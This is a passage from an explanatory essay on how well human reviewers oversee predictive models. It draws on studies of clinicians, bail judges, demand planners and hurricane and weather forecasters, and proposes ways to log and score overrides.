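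These warnings require a reliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs. DiSorbo and colleagues knew which inputs were unusual, but a working service has to rely on out-of-distribution flags, which can be worse than the model's own confidence at finding errors. Suppose 200 of the invented service's 10,000 monthly cases are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 80% of them along with 5% of the familiar ones. It will issue 160 correct warnings and 490 false ones, and reviewers may soon start ignoring the warnings. It will also wrongly mark the other 40 unfamiliar cases as ones where reviewers should trust the model.

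After a concept shift, even a perfect detector of unusual inputs could fail to flag predictions that are now wrong. The experiments also measured how far people's final predictions were from the best ones, so they do not show how often a warning would lead a nurse to reject a false sepsis alert.

### Confidence figures and explanations

Displaying the model's confidence to direct reviewers' attention can lead them to examine a case less carefully without making good use of the prediction. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues mentioned earlier, participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet they still gave its predictions too little weight. The researchers attribute this underweighting mostly to participants' overconfidence in their own information.

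The figure may also be wrong, particularly after a shift. A service should check that the figure is calibrated on recent cases before showing it to anyone, and remove it if it no longer matches outcomes.

Explanations are supposed to help reviewers see when a model has reached its answer for a bad reason. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested this by asking 457 US clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased. One predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanations were coloured overlays showing which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the model.

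| AI predictions shown | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, and that gain could be due to chance. The overlays sometimes highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have made the problem visible. But about two thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many may not have been looking for signs of bias.

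Explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct. The participants were laypeople who judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions.

An explanation is more useful when a reviewer can check it against independent evidence. A screener given the explanation "high risk because of three previous referrals" can look up the referrals, but a clinician given an overlay on an X-ray has to guess why the highlighted area mattered. After a concept shift, an explanation could accurately describe how the model reached its answer without showing that the reasoning no longer works.

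### Judging first and having time to judge

Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the model's output did not help the heart-sound participants. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had better results with lay people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people decide first, wait, or ask to see the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced but did not eliminate overreliance on wrong suggestions, and they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most. The two studies' results differ too much to support a general rule, but asking for the reviewer's answer first is still useful for measuring unaided accuracy.

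Participants in the study by Buçinca and colleagues tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Reviewers' opinions are therefore an unreliable guide to which measures work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a similar mismatch in a study of software developers, who took 19% longer to finish their tasks with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster.

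Whichever design a service chooses, a review can't be independent if the reviewer has no time to look at anything besides the output. The FDA treats urgent software differently for this reason. Managers can limit the number of cases per shift, but they should also compare how long it takes to accept an output with how long it takes to change one. *Bias in the loop* reports an experiment in which people who had to correct every AI error they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. If a doctor can accept a sepsis score with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the form will encourage acceptance. A service could let the reviewer reject the output first and give reasons later, or ask for a brief reason in both cases.

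In the same experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. Vinas and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between physicians' attitudes and how closely they followed the labels. The results may differ because annotators can see an error in the item itself, whereas Vinas's physicians had to infer it from many patients' recoveries. Choosing sceptical reviewers might therefore help catch visible mistakes but not a change in what the inputs predict.

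### Planted errors

Reviewers can become less careful when a model is very good, because they rarely find anything to correct. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI recommendations some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse one.

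People also miss more of what they are looking for simply because it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did.

Airports try to counter this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. In a later laboratory study, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses in the periods that followed, when targets were rare again.

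Showing reviewers a system's failures during training can also help. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated adviser. Participants who had seen the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly.

Planted errors do not necessarily improve review overall. The later study by Wolfe and colleagues suggests that when targets are rare, people mainly become less willing to report them, not less able to see them. Making people more willing to report targets would also produce more false alarms. Suppose planted errors raise the invented service's catch rate from 60% to 75% and its wrongful override rate from 3% to 5%. When 4% of outputs are wrong, the monthly loss from reviewing everything grows from 14,800 units to 28,000. When 12% are wrong, the monthly gain from reviewing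 everything barely changes, from 35,600 units to 36,000. A service should therefore measure both rates before and after introducing planted errors.

Planted errors are probably least necessary for reviewers who see only selected cases. In the invented service's flagged group, for example, one output in five is already wrong. A service that plants errors in live work must reveal each one before anyone can act on it, and exclude them from its estimate of the model's error rate.

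### Practice without the model

People who always work with a model may lose the skills they need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

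| | Examinations | Adenoma found in |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation.

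But the study was observational, and something other than AI may have changed. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and a heavier workload could have made doctors less thorough. The patients may also have differed in ways the records did not capture. Detection with AI was lower in the second period than unaided detection had been in the first, although randomised trials have generally found that such systems help doctors find more adenomas. That difference could be due to chance, but a change in patients or working conditions could also explain it. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill, so the doctors might instead have become less attentive when the AI was absent.

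The Polish study is a good reason to keep measuring doctors' unaided performance, but it does not establish how much skill they lose. It also does not support the usual remedy of regular practice without the model. Almost half of the examinations in the second period were unaided, and detection in them was still lower than in the first period. If the doctors were losing skill, a few unaided cases a month might not be enough. Practice with feedback on old cases with known answers seems more promising and puts no patient at risk, but the study did not test it.

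Loss of skill matters most if a service has to stop using its model. Article 26 may require a hospital to suspend a failing system, and the hospital would then depend on its staff's ability to work without it.

### Ben Green's argument and a reply

The weaknesses in these measures raise doubts about the laws that rely on them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, such as recognising wrong outputs and correcting for bias, so the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can defend a flawed or controversial tool by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, even if that person rarely changes anything. When someone is harmed, the blame can fall on that front-line worker instead of the officials who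 bought the tool or the company that made it.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Defenders of mandatory review can reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. When a law requires a human decision, someone must answer for that decision, and the person affected has someone to challenge. The law can also give staff the authority to override an output or stop the system. Without such a law, an organisation could remove these powers to save money. Some reviewers also catch errors. Allegheny's screeners often disregarded scores that were too low, which they could not have done if the agency had acted on the scores automatically.

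The reply is strongest where reviewers have real authority and enough information to use it. A clerk who needs a manager's permission to reject a score has little control over the result, and it would be unfair to hold that clerk responsible. Reviewers must also notice that a system has failed before they can stop it, and few of the heart-sound participants noticed. A service should therefore also give the power to stop the system to someone who monitors results across many cases.

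Green's evidence counts against accepting the presence of a reviewer as proof that a tool is safe, though it does not show that agencies should abolish human review. Much would therefore depend on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that reviewers have had training and can override the system, but measuring how many errors they catch requires a test like those described earlier. Because Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, the regulator would also have to decide what counts as a pass.

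## What the records of forecasters who override models show

Green wants agencies to prove that human oversight works before they rely on it. Forecasting is one of the few fields with enough records to try this, because forecasters routinely save the model's forecast, their own version and what happened. The US National Hurricane Center, for example, predicts the position and wind speed of each tropical storm every six hours, up to five days ahead. After each season it compares those predictions with what the storms did. Its *Forecast Verification* (2026) page lists the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts going back to 1970.

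A forecast also doesn't affect what a hurricane does, whereas a hospital's treatment can change what happens to a patient. Sales figures are slightly less independent of the forecast than hurricanes are, because a shop that forecasts too little may run out of stock, and its records will then understate what customers wanted.

### Forecast value added

Forecast value added measures how much human changes improve or worsen the accuracy of a model's forecasts. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives the example of a program that predicts sales of 600 units. A planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. The program's error is 20 units and the planner's is 70, so the change added 50 units of error.

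A percentage makes different products or storms easier to compare:

value added (%) = 100 × (model's error − human's error) / model's error

In the example this is −250%. The Hurricane Center uses the same formula to calculate what it calls skill, but it normally substitutes the error of a simple baseline for the model's error. That baseline uses no information about the current state of the atmosphere, so a forecaster can easily beat it without improving on the best model. Measuring the value of an override requires comparing the person's forecast with the one they could have left unchanged.

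The result is a single average, so a planner whose good and bad changes cancel out gets the same score as one who changes nothing. The two planners would have different catch rates and wrongful override rates.

### Planners who change sales forecasts

Manufacturers and retailers use software to predict how much of each product they will sell, and planners then alter many of the predictions. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products, though the results varied between datasets.

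Upward changes to a forecast were more likely to make it worse, while downward changes typically improved it, particularly when they were large. Fildes and Goodwin's earlier study of more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies suggests a reason. Planners there shared the enthusiasm of their colleagues in sales and marketing, and at the three non-retail companies more than a third of upward changes went in the wrong direction. Planners who lowered a forecast seem to have been more realistic.

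At those three companies, all the changes together reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Making only the downward changes would have reduced it by more than 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin want planners to make upward changes more carefully and on better evidence. They don't recommend banning them, because a company about to promote a product may have good reason to expect higher sales.

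Small changes to forecasts achieved very little, and many looked like attempts to show that the planner was doing something. Fildes and Goodwin think planners make large changes only when they have reliable information, because managers may ask questions if a large change goes wrong. A consultant told the researchers that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on and fewer as they tire. The pharmaceutical company in the study held 17 review meetings a month, which used about 80 hours of staff time.

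Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the software lacked, such as the date of a promotion, although that is when their adjustments should help most. Planners seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or less informative. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a 2024 talk about the same data, Fildes and Goodwin say that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt a change. Such an error may be due to chance, in which case the planner is reacting to noise. Allegheny's screeners did well with information that their tool lacked, but the demand records suggest that having such information is not enough to improve a forecast.

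Fildes and colleagues report that a procedure to correct the planners' own bias improved the adjusted forecasts. To see how such a correction can work, suppose that whenever a planner raises a forecast by 30 units, sales exceed the original forecast by 10 on average. A program could then keep a third of each increase, which would preserve the planner's knowledge of which products will sell better while removing the habitual exaggeration. This works only if the habit stays the same. If the market changed and the planner's increases became about right, the program would remove two thirds of each necessary change.

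The fourth company in the 2007 study, a national retailer, shows how measurements of forecast error can mislead. Its planners' upward changes appeared to raise the average error from 32% to 65%, but the researchers discovered that the planners were often estimating a level that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out, rather than the most likely sales. The planners had never written down this definition, and other managers could easily have mistaken their figures for ordinary forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to forecast the most likely demand first and then allow for the cost of running out as a separate step.

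### Weather forecasters and corrected models

Weather forecasters have had more success against their models, though how much depends on the model. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak, Bailey and colleagues examined forecasts from a US government centre. For rainfall they used the threat score, which is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. For an inch or more of rain over the coming day, human forecasts scored 20% to 40% higher than two American models over two decades, and 5% to 15% higher than the leading European model between 2008 and 2012.

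Part of this advantage may have come from newer observations, because the models' forecasts were available three to seven hours before the human ones. The forecasters also depended heavily on the models. From 1993 to 2012, their yearly scores correlated closely with those of the two American models (0.91 and 0.88).

Forecasters also improved on a standard statistical temperature forecast based on one of the American models. The gains were generally large when they changed the predicted maximum by at least 8°F (4.4°C). Similarly, planners' larger changes were the useful ones.

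But the human forecasts did not beat the best automated product, a bias-corrected ensemble, for either rainfall or temperature. The ensemble combines many model runs and adjusts for their usual errors. Its rainfall version was ready about an hour before the human forecast and did about as well, even for three inches of rain in a day. A fairly simple calculation could therefore also supply much of what forecasters added to a raw model.

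The centre's method for correcting temperature models shows how simple such a calculation can be. At each location, the software kept a running estimate of the model's bias and subtracted it from the next forecast:

new bias = 98% of the old bias + 2% of the latest error

Because the software gives the latest error little weight, one strange day has little effect, but the correction is also slow. If a model suddenly began to predict temperatures that were 5°F too high, the software would need about 34 updates to remove half of the new error. An alert forecaster could make that correction much sooner, though Novak and colleagues did not test whether forecasters did.

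### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report*, show that the Hurricane Center's human forecasters set accuracy records for Atlantic track forecasts at every lead time in 2024. The centre began using AI models in its operations in 2025. The report on that season, by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), compares the official human forecasts with the available models, including one from Google DeepMind.

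| 2025 season | Atlantic | Eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Storm's track | DeepMind slightly better up to 3 days ahead | DeepMind better from 2 to 5 days ahead |
| Storm's wind speed | Humans better than every model at 12 hours and 4 days, about level with DeepMind otherwise | Humans about level with the best combinations of models |

The official Atlantic forecasts predicted storm tracks more accurately than the established combinations of models and every individual model except DeepMind's. The comparison leaves out the season's first two Atlantic storms and first five Pacific ones, because DeepMind's forecasts weren't yet available.

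Forecasters seemed to do particularly well on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. They detected more of these episodes than the models did and had a better threat score, so their higher detection rate did not come simply from issuing more warnings. These results cover 2023 to 2025, and the DeepMind model was available for only part of the 2025 season, so they do not establish that people predict rapid intensification better than the newest AI models.

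The gap in track accuracy between DeepMind's model and the official forecasts widened in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center. Up to September 6, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones. The two were about equally accurate on wind speed, and both did worse than an automated combination that weights models by their past performance and corrects their biases. Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific. The Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, Isaias, arrived in October, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records*.

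The centre accepts somewhat larger errors to keep its forecasts steady, since officials cannot easily plan an evacuation around a track that swings back and forth every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smaller average error, but its predicted track jumped about while the official one moved gradually east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A calculation of forecast value added would count the forecasters' caution as a loss and omit its benefits.

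Human forecasters aren't always steadier than AI models. In KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the centre's director, Michael Brennan, says the AI models had been more consistent from one run to the next. His forecasters based their predictions for Isaias closely on DeepMind's. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models initially predicted the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana, but it came ashore in the Florida Panhandle, where DeepMind had predicted.

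The forecasters deserve credit for choosing the right model when the models disagreed. But an official forecast that follows DeepMind so closely is no longer an independent check on it, and a bad DeepMind forecast could mislead the centre. Blending models only partly protects against this. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* reports that the centre added DeepMind's model to some of its automated combinations in 2026, so those combinations will share some of its errors.

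Forecasters also have little idea why an AI model predicts what it does. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that this made him uncomfortable. Without an explanation, forecasters have to judge the model largely by its past record, which may be a poor guide to unprecedented weather.

### Record-breaking weather

A physics-based weather model solves equations that apply on record-breaking days as on any other. An AI model learns from a few decades of past weather, so it might be expected to fail when the weather goes beyond the range of that data. In April 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that AI models were worse than physics-based ones at predicting record heat, cold and wind, which seemed to confirm this expectation.

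Two months later, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They found that in most settings the AI models forecast extremes more informatively than the physics-based models, including record-breaking extremes.

The two groups scored the forecasts differently. Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the errors only on occasions when a record occurred. This method ignores false alarms, so a model that constantly predicted records would do well. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Biegert, Allen and colleagues used every occasion, whether or not a record occurred. They also converted each forecast into a set of probabilities, based on what had happened when the same model made similar forecasts. This removes a model's tendency to predict too high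 or too low, and so measures how good its forecasts could be after correction. They fitted the correction to the same data they used for scoring, an advantage that a working weather service wouldn't have.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then set out to find how much the scoring mattered. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* compared three AI models with HRES, the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using forecasts from 2022 for one to ten days ahead. A record was a value beyond anything seen at that place in that month from 1979 to 2017. The table converts their rates for heat into numbers of forecasts.

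| For every 1,000 heat records that occurred | Correctly forecast | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora (AI) | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES caught the most records but raised by far the most false alarms. The AI models also missed more of the cold and wind records than HRES did. They missed at least 90% of the wind records, while HRES missed 62%.

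The models' ranking depends on how the score penalizes misses and false alarms. Suppose the record is 40°C. A forecast of 39°C is a miss if the temperature reaches 41°C, and a forecast of 41°C is a false alarm if it reaches only 39°C. Squared error calculated only on record days gives the miss a penalty of 4 and ignores the false alarm. HRES generally ranked first on this measure. An alternative that concentrates on values above the record gives the miss a penalty of 1 and the false alarm a penalty of 3. On that measure, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

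The researchers separated the information in the forecasts from their calibration and found that the models had roughly the same amount of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. The differences came mostly from how readily each model predicted a record. AI models of this kind learn to minimise their average error, so they tend to forecast the middle of the range of possibilities. If there is a 30% chance of 41°C and a 70% chance of 37°C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38.2°C, which does not show that a record is possible even if the model has learned the odds perfectly.

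For someone acting on the forecasts, the better model depends on how much precautions and losses cost. Per 1,000 heat records, acting on every HRES warning instead of every Aurora warning means taking 1,141 more precautions and preventing 263 more losses. By the cost-loss rule, that is worthwhile if a precaution costs less than about 23% of the loss it prevents, which is true for many users who face severe weather. They could also keep Aurora and act when it predicts a temperature slightly below the record, which would catch more records but cause more false alarms.

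The comparison covers one year and one physics-based model, and all four models give a single forecast instead of a range. Newer AI models produce many possible outcomes, so they can show a small chance of a record without predicting one. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that such models missed fewer heat records than the European centre's physics-based ensemble. The AI models did better in every region and at every lead time tested, and weather station observations confirmed the results. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports similar success for most of the weather variables it examined.

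The new models still have weaknesses. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested a DeepMind model called FGN on tropical cyclones from 2025. It predicted the location better than the European ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, but tended to underestimate the strongest winds. A forecaster who knew this could raise the predicted wind speed, or a program could do it automatically. Local 10 describes one such fix, introduced in August 2026, for a European AI model that had badly underestimated hurricane winds the year before. In tests on the 2025 storms, the fix cut the model's error to a third.

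These studies of record-breaking weather don't show that AI models can handle any unfamiliar input. A temperature that breaks the record for one place in May may be ordinary there in July, or common a few hundred kilometres away, so the model could have learned from similar conditions. A sensor that starts reporting in different units, for example, would make the input unfamiliar in another way. The studies also didn't include human forecasters, so they can't show whether people would have corrected the models' misses.

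Famous forecasts can't show whether bold predictions are wise, because of the forecaster's dilemma. In 2025, while Hurricane Melissa was still in Category 1, the Hurricane Center correctly predicted that it would reach Category 5, relying largely on DeepMind, according to KSL. Judging such predictions also requires counting the storms that forecasters wrongly predicted would strengthen rapidly.

### What planners and weather forecasters have in common

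In both fields, people's large changes helped more than their small ones, and automatic corrections achieved some of the gains available from human judgement. But the studies used different baselines. Novak and colleagues compared forecasters with the best automated product available, while the demand studies compared planners with whatever their company's software produced. Fildes and Goodwin found that some companies gave the software only three years of sales data, or even six months, because planners believed that older figures no longer applied. A planner can therefore greatly improve a forecast that a longer sales history would have improved without human adjustment.

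Hurricane forecasters face no pressure from a sales department to raise their forecasts, but their Atlantic wind forecasts for four and five days ahead were still biased, averaging too low in 2025. The centre measured and published that bias, storm by storm, within months of the season's end. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for changing a forecast, but none of the four companies the researchers visited did so effectively, so their planners would have had trouble learning which of the previous year's reasons had been good ones.

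The weather forecasters may have done better because they got better feedback, but they also had several good models to compare and a clearly defined quantity to predict. Nobody has varied these conditions separately, so the records can't show how much planners would improve if their companies tracked their accuracy and changed nothing else.

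## Applying forecasters' review practices in medicine and public safety

Hospitals, courts and child-protection agencies could copy most of what good forecasting teams do. They could keep the model's original output, record why a reviewer changed it, and later count how often the change was right. Counting is the hardest part, because a doctor's or judge's decision can change the outcome or prevent anyone from seeing it.

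### The original output and the reason for changing it

Keeping the model's original output is the easiest practice to transfer, and it is needed to score overrides. A sepsis score can change every 15 minutes, so the record should show which score the reviewer saw, when they saw it, and what threshold applied.

Useful reasons for overrides are hard to collect. The forecasting textbook OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments* advises organisations to make people document and justify each change to a forecast, partly because the effort discourages unnecessary changes. Hospitals have long asked staff for reasons when they override drug-safety alerts, most of which come from simple rules rather than predictive models, but the answers are often poor. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about four million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals.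 Staff chose no reason for 37.7% of them, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the alert was overridden. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC".

Some overrides only postpone a decision and don't indicate disagreement. Doctors overrode 60% of the blood-pressure alerts in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of patients with kidney disease. Their most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A log that counted these postponements as rejections would make the alert look worse than it was.

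Override comments can still be valuable when people read them. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) investigated whether they could reveal faulty alerts. The idea arose after a student reviewing overrides at the researchers' own institution happened to notice odd comments, which led to the discovery of five malfunctions, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*. Aaron and colleagues recommend monitoring all override comments regularly if possible. Fildes and Goodwin similarly want forecasters to investigate the reasons for large errors, without blaming anyone.

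A short list of reasons would be easier to analyse than free text. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts clinicians' overrides by cause. A clinician may know something about the patient that the system doesn't, or may judge the same evidence differently. Other overrides come from a local protocol, a lack of time or staff, or a lack of the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. If 35 of 50 doctors rejected a good heart-failure drug because they had never started a patient on it, a system that learned from their overrides might stop recommending the drug. Few doctors would choose "lack of skill" from a menu, and Singh and colleagues would infer it from patterns of behaviour. Their scheme, which grew out of work at the company Altitude, is still a proposal, and they are testing its predictions.

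### A log of 500 overrides

Suppose the invented hospital service asks reviewers, whenever they override a yes-or-no output, whether they knew something relevant that was missing from the model's input. For example, a reviewer might know that a patient had taken a drug before without harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports that this is a common reason for overriding allergy alerts. Also suppose that the service later learns the right answer in all 500 cases.

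| Basis for the override | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Net gain in correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside information | 200 | 150 | 50 | +100 |
| No outside information | 300 | 140 | 160 | −20 |
| All | 500 | 290 | 210 | +80 |

If reviewers had accepted the model's output in the other 300 cases, the total gain would have been 100 instead of 80. A manager who saw only the total of 80 would probably keep the policy.

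It is unclear from those 300 overrides whether reviewers made the outputs more or less accurate. Reviewers were right 47% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 52%, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 54 correct outputs to a gain of 14. The tally also gives every mistake equal weight. If the 140 right overrides each found a missed illness and the 160 wrong ones each led to an unnecessary blood test, the hospital should want reviewers to keep making them. It should therefore count overrides that add a treatment separately from those that cancel one.

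Reviewers may also learn to answer "yes" to avoid awkward questions. Asking them what the information was and checking a sample of their answers would make this harder.

### Testing whether people know more than the model

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) tested whether emergency doctors use information that a standard risk score lacks. They studied 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The score, called the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts about each patient, including blood pressure and haemoglobin, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse.

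The researchers paired patients who were identical on the nine facts. In 44 of 1,000 pairs, doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two went on to have a serious outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the admitted patient was the one who had the serious outcome. If the doctors' decisions had depended only on the nine facts and chance, this should have happened in about 22. The test doesn't show what else the doctors knew, but it is good evidence that replacing them with any model limited to those nine facts would lose useful information.

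*Predicting Pediatric Surgical Durations* (2016) reports a similar benefit in predicting the length of children's operations, which hospitals can observe after each one. Models based on electronic records predicted about as well as experts did, and models that also used surgeons' input did significantly better than either the experts or the records-only models.

The value of outside information may depend on how a service asks for it. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information only they have, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. For example, a doctor would estimate how much a blood thinner adds to a patient's risk, but would not adjust for blood pressure, which the risk score already includes. This prevents people's inconsistent weighing of facts the algorithm already has from affecting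 the forecast. The supporting experiments used students and online workers, so the method's use by clinicians remains a proposal.

Extra information can also make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation, along with facts the algorithm didn't use. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and 10% did better. Both groups overrode it about equally often, and for defendants who were similar in the data the algorithm used. But in a survey, the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and finances.

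The rule "override only on outside information" is too loose for a court. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that judges may override a prediction because of a stereotype as well as real knowledge, and that measures to make them think harder about uncertain predictions could give biased overrides more influence. A court could list the kinds of information that justify an override, based on what has improved predictions in the past.

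### Small changes, habitual bias and automated rivals

Planners waste time making small changes to sales forecasts. In a hospital, the size of a change to a patient's estimated risk matters less than whether it crosses a threshold. If treatment starts at a risk of 20%, raising the estimate from 8% to 11% doesn't affect treatment, but raising it from 19% to 21% starts it. The equivalent practice would be to let reviewers change the action but discourage them from adjusting the risk estimate for its own sake. This seems sensible but is still only a proposal.

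Reviewers' habitual bias can be corrected only if their habits are stable. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that small formulas could reproduce most decisions by magistrates in misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which is some evidence of stable habits. However, some magistrates treated similar defendants very differently, so a correction based on the average magistrate would be wrong for many individuals.

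It is also easy to mistake a preference for a bias. A doctor who admits too many patients may be overestimating their risk, which is a prediction error, or may think a missed bleed is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital, which is a preference. Even when there is a prediction error, a program that altered a judge's or doctor's decision without telling them would defeat the purpose of having a person decide. Showing reviewers their own record would be more appropriate, though the studies of judges and doctors described here did not test this.

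The bleeding study shows why the choice of automated rival matters. About 42% of the patients had one of the serious outcomes.

| Rule for admitting patients | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting only patients who score above 7 gives the highest accuracy, but of every 1,000 patients, this rule would send home about 113 who went on to have a serious outcome, compared with about four sent home by the doctors. A cut-off of 1 is a fairer comparison because it comes close to the doctors' sensitivity while admitting fewer people than they did. A service should choose the comparison rule based on the losses it wants to avoid, and then ask whether human review improves the rule's decisions.

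### Outcomes that the decision hides or changes

Forecasters can check whether a hurricane arrived as predicted, because the forecast does not affect the hurricane. A judge who detains a defendant cannot learn whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Judges therefore get feedback when they override a model's recommendation to detain, but almost none when they override a recommendation to release. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers could also recommend overrides, and nearly all of their recommendations were for detention.

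When some outcomes are hidden, a log may not show whether overrides helped or hurt. If half of the 300 overrides without outside information had hidden outcomes, and reviewers were right in 70 of the 150 visible cases, they could have been right in anywhere from 70 to 220 of the 300. The net effect could then range from a loss of 160 correct outputs to a gain of 140.

*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) explains that the outcomes of released defendants can be a badly misleading guide to how detained defendants with the same recorded characteristics would have behaved, because judges probably act on facts that the data omit. If a judge detains the one defendant who threatened a witness and releases others with the same criminal record, their outcomes will make him look safer than he was. The comparison becomes more misleading as judges get better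 at using such facts.

Treatment creates a different problem, because the outcome is visible but the doctor may have changed it. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis, doctors treat them all, and 10 develop it. The model's estimate may have been four times the true risk, or treatment may have prevented 30 cases. The same doubt arises when a doctor treats a patient against the model's recommendation and the patient stays well. If developers retrain the model on these records, it could classify patients who need treatment as safe without it.

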